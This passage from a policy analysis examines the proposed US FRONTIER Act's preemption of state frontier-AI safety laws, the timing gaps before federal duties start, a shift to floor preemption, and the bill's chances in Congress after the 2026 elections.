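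The rules would be harder to correct because the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If small biology models turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

### Preempting the states before the replacement works

The Institute for Security and Technology raised the main objection to this kind of federal bill in its June commentary on OpenAI's blueprint. Congress can pass a one-sentence preemption clause that takes effect immediately, but evaluation methods, definitions and qualified assessors take years to develop. The institute warned that if preemption comes first, the state laws will be gone before the federal system can function. It cited a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, for which the government still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident four years later.

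The FRONTIER Act, which came out five weeks after that warning, has the same problem. Its preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but many of its duties would start later. The table shows what would happen if Congress enacted the July text on 1 July 2027.

| Duty | State rules that would stop on 1 July 2027 | Latest start of the federal duty | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published with each new model | California's and others | 1 July 2027 | None |
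| Incident reports | California's, New York's and Illinois's | 28 December 2027, when the reporting channel is due | 6 months |
| Safety frameworks | California's and New York's | 1 July 2028 | 12 months |
| Audits of whether developers follow their frameworks | Illinois's, due to begin in January 2028 | 1 July 2028 | 6 months |
| Assessments of whether frameworks are good enough | None | A year after Commerce licenses the first verifier able to take on the work | No state rule to lose |

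These are the gaps if officials meet every deadline. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the government's testing centre. The only funding in the FRONTIER Act is fees that cover the cost of registering developers. Its new Under Secretary would have to write several sets of rules in the first 180 days.

In the formula, the state laws are a provisional rule already in force. Preempting them early would remove that rule during the months that D covers. With h at 3 per cent, a 12-month gap carries the same 31 per cent chance as before that the window closes with nothing in place. This overstates the danger because developers would probably keep the frameworks they have published, the EU's rules would still apply, and the Secretary could issue emergency orders from the first day. State laws that apply to every business would also survive, so the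 bill wouldn't end California's lawsuit against OpenAI.

The clause's scope is somewhat uncertain. A state could argue that a law already in force imposes no "new" obligation. But Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets in its *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), so companies would contest that argument in court.

Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption in each area until the Under Secretary certifies that the federal replacement is running. The reporting channel would have to open before the states' incident rules lapsed, and federal audits would have to begin before Illinois's ended. The companies would then have an interest in a well-funded federal office.

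### The bill after the elections

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaces the clause with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

A federal floor would suit a government that wants to keep learning, because every state would share the same minimum and could still test additions to it. If Illinois's audits found failures that federal audits missed, Congress could copy Illinois's audits. But it would be hard to decide which law is more protective, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) leaves that question open. A state might require reports within 24 hours but only of incidents that injured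 someone, making its law stricter than the federal bill on timing but looser on which incidents it covers. Congress would have to tell courts to compare laws provision by provision.

Industry would lose the single rulebook it wants. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, of which frontier laws are a small part.

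The rewrite's political prospects in the House are better than the prospects of a new law. Democrats won the November elections and will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her changes would also widen incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement.

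But President Trump remains in office, and his stated policy is to keep AI rules minimally burdensome. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A united Democratic party would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and losing Obernolte would make that harder. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in several areas but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

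*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Speakers at a debate on 1 December were more cautious, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC did not expect one. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. He also said that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. The first Illinois audits could help them do that.

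If Congress passed the July text in December 2027, developers would not need a federal safety framework until December 2028. That is 24 months away, the same wait that gave a 52 per cent chance of being too late in the first example. Until then, state rules would apply unless the federal law had already overridden them.
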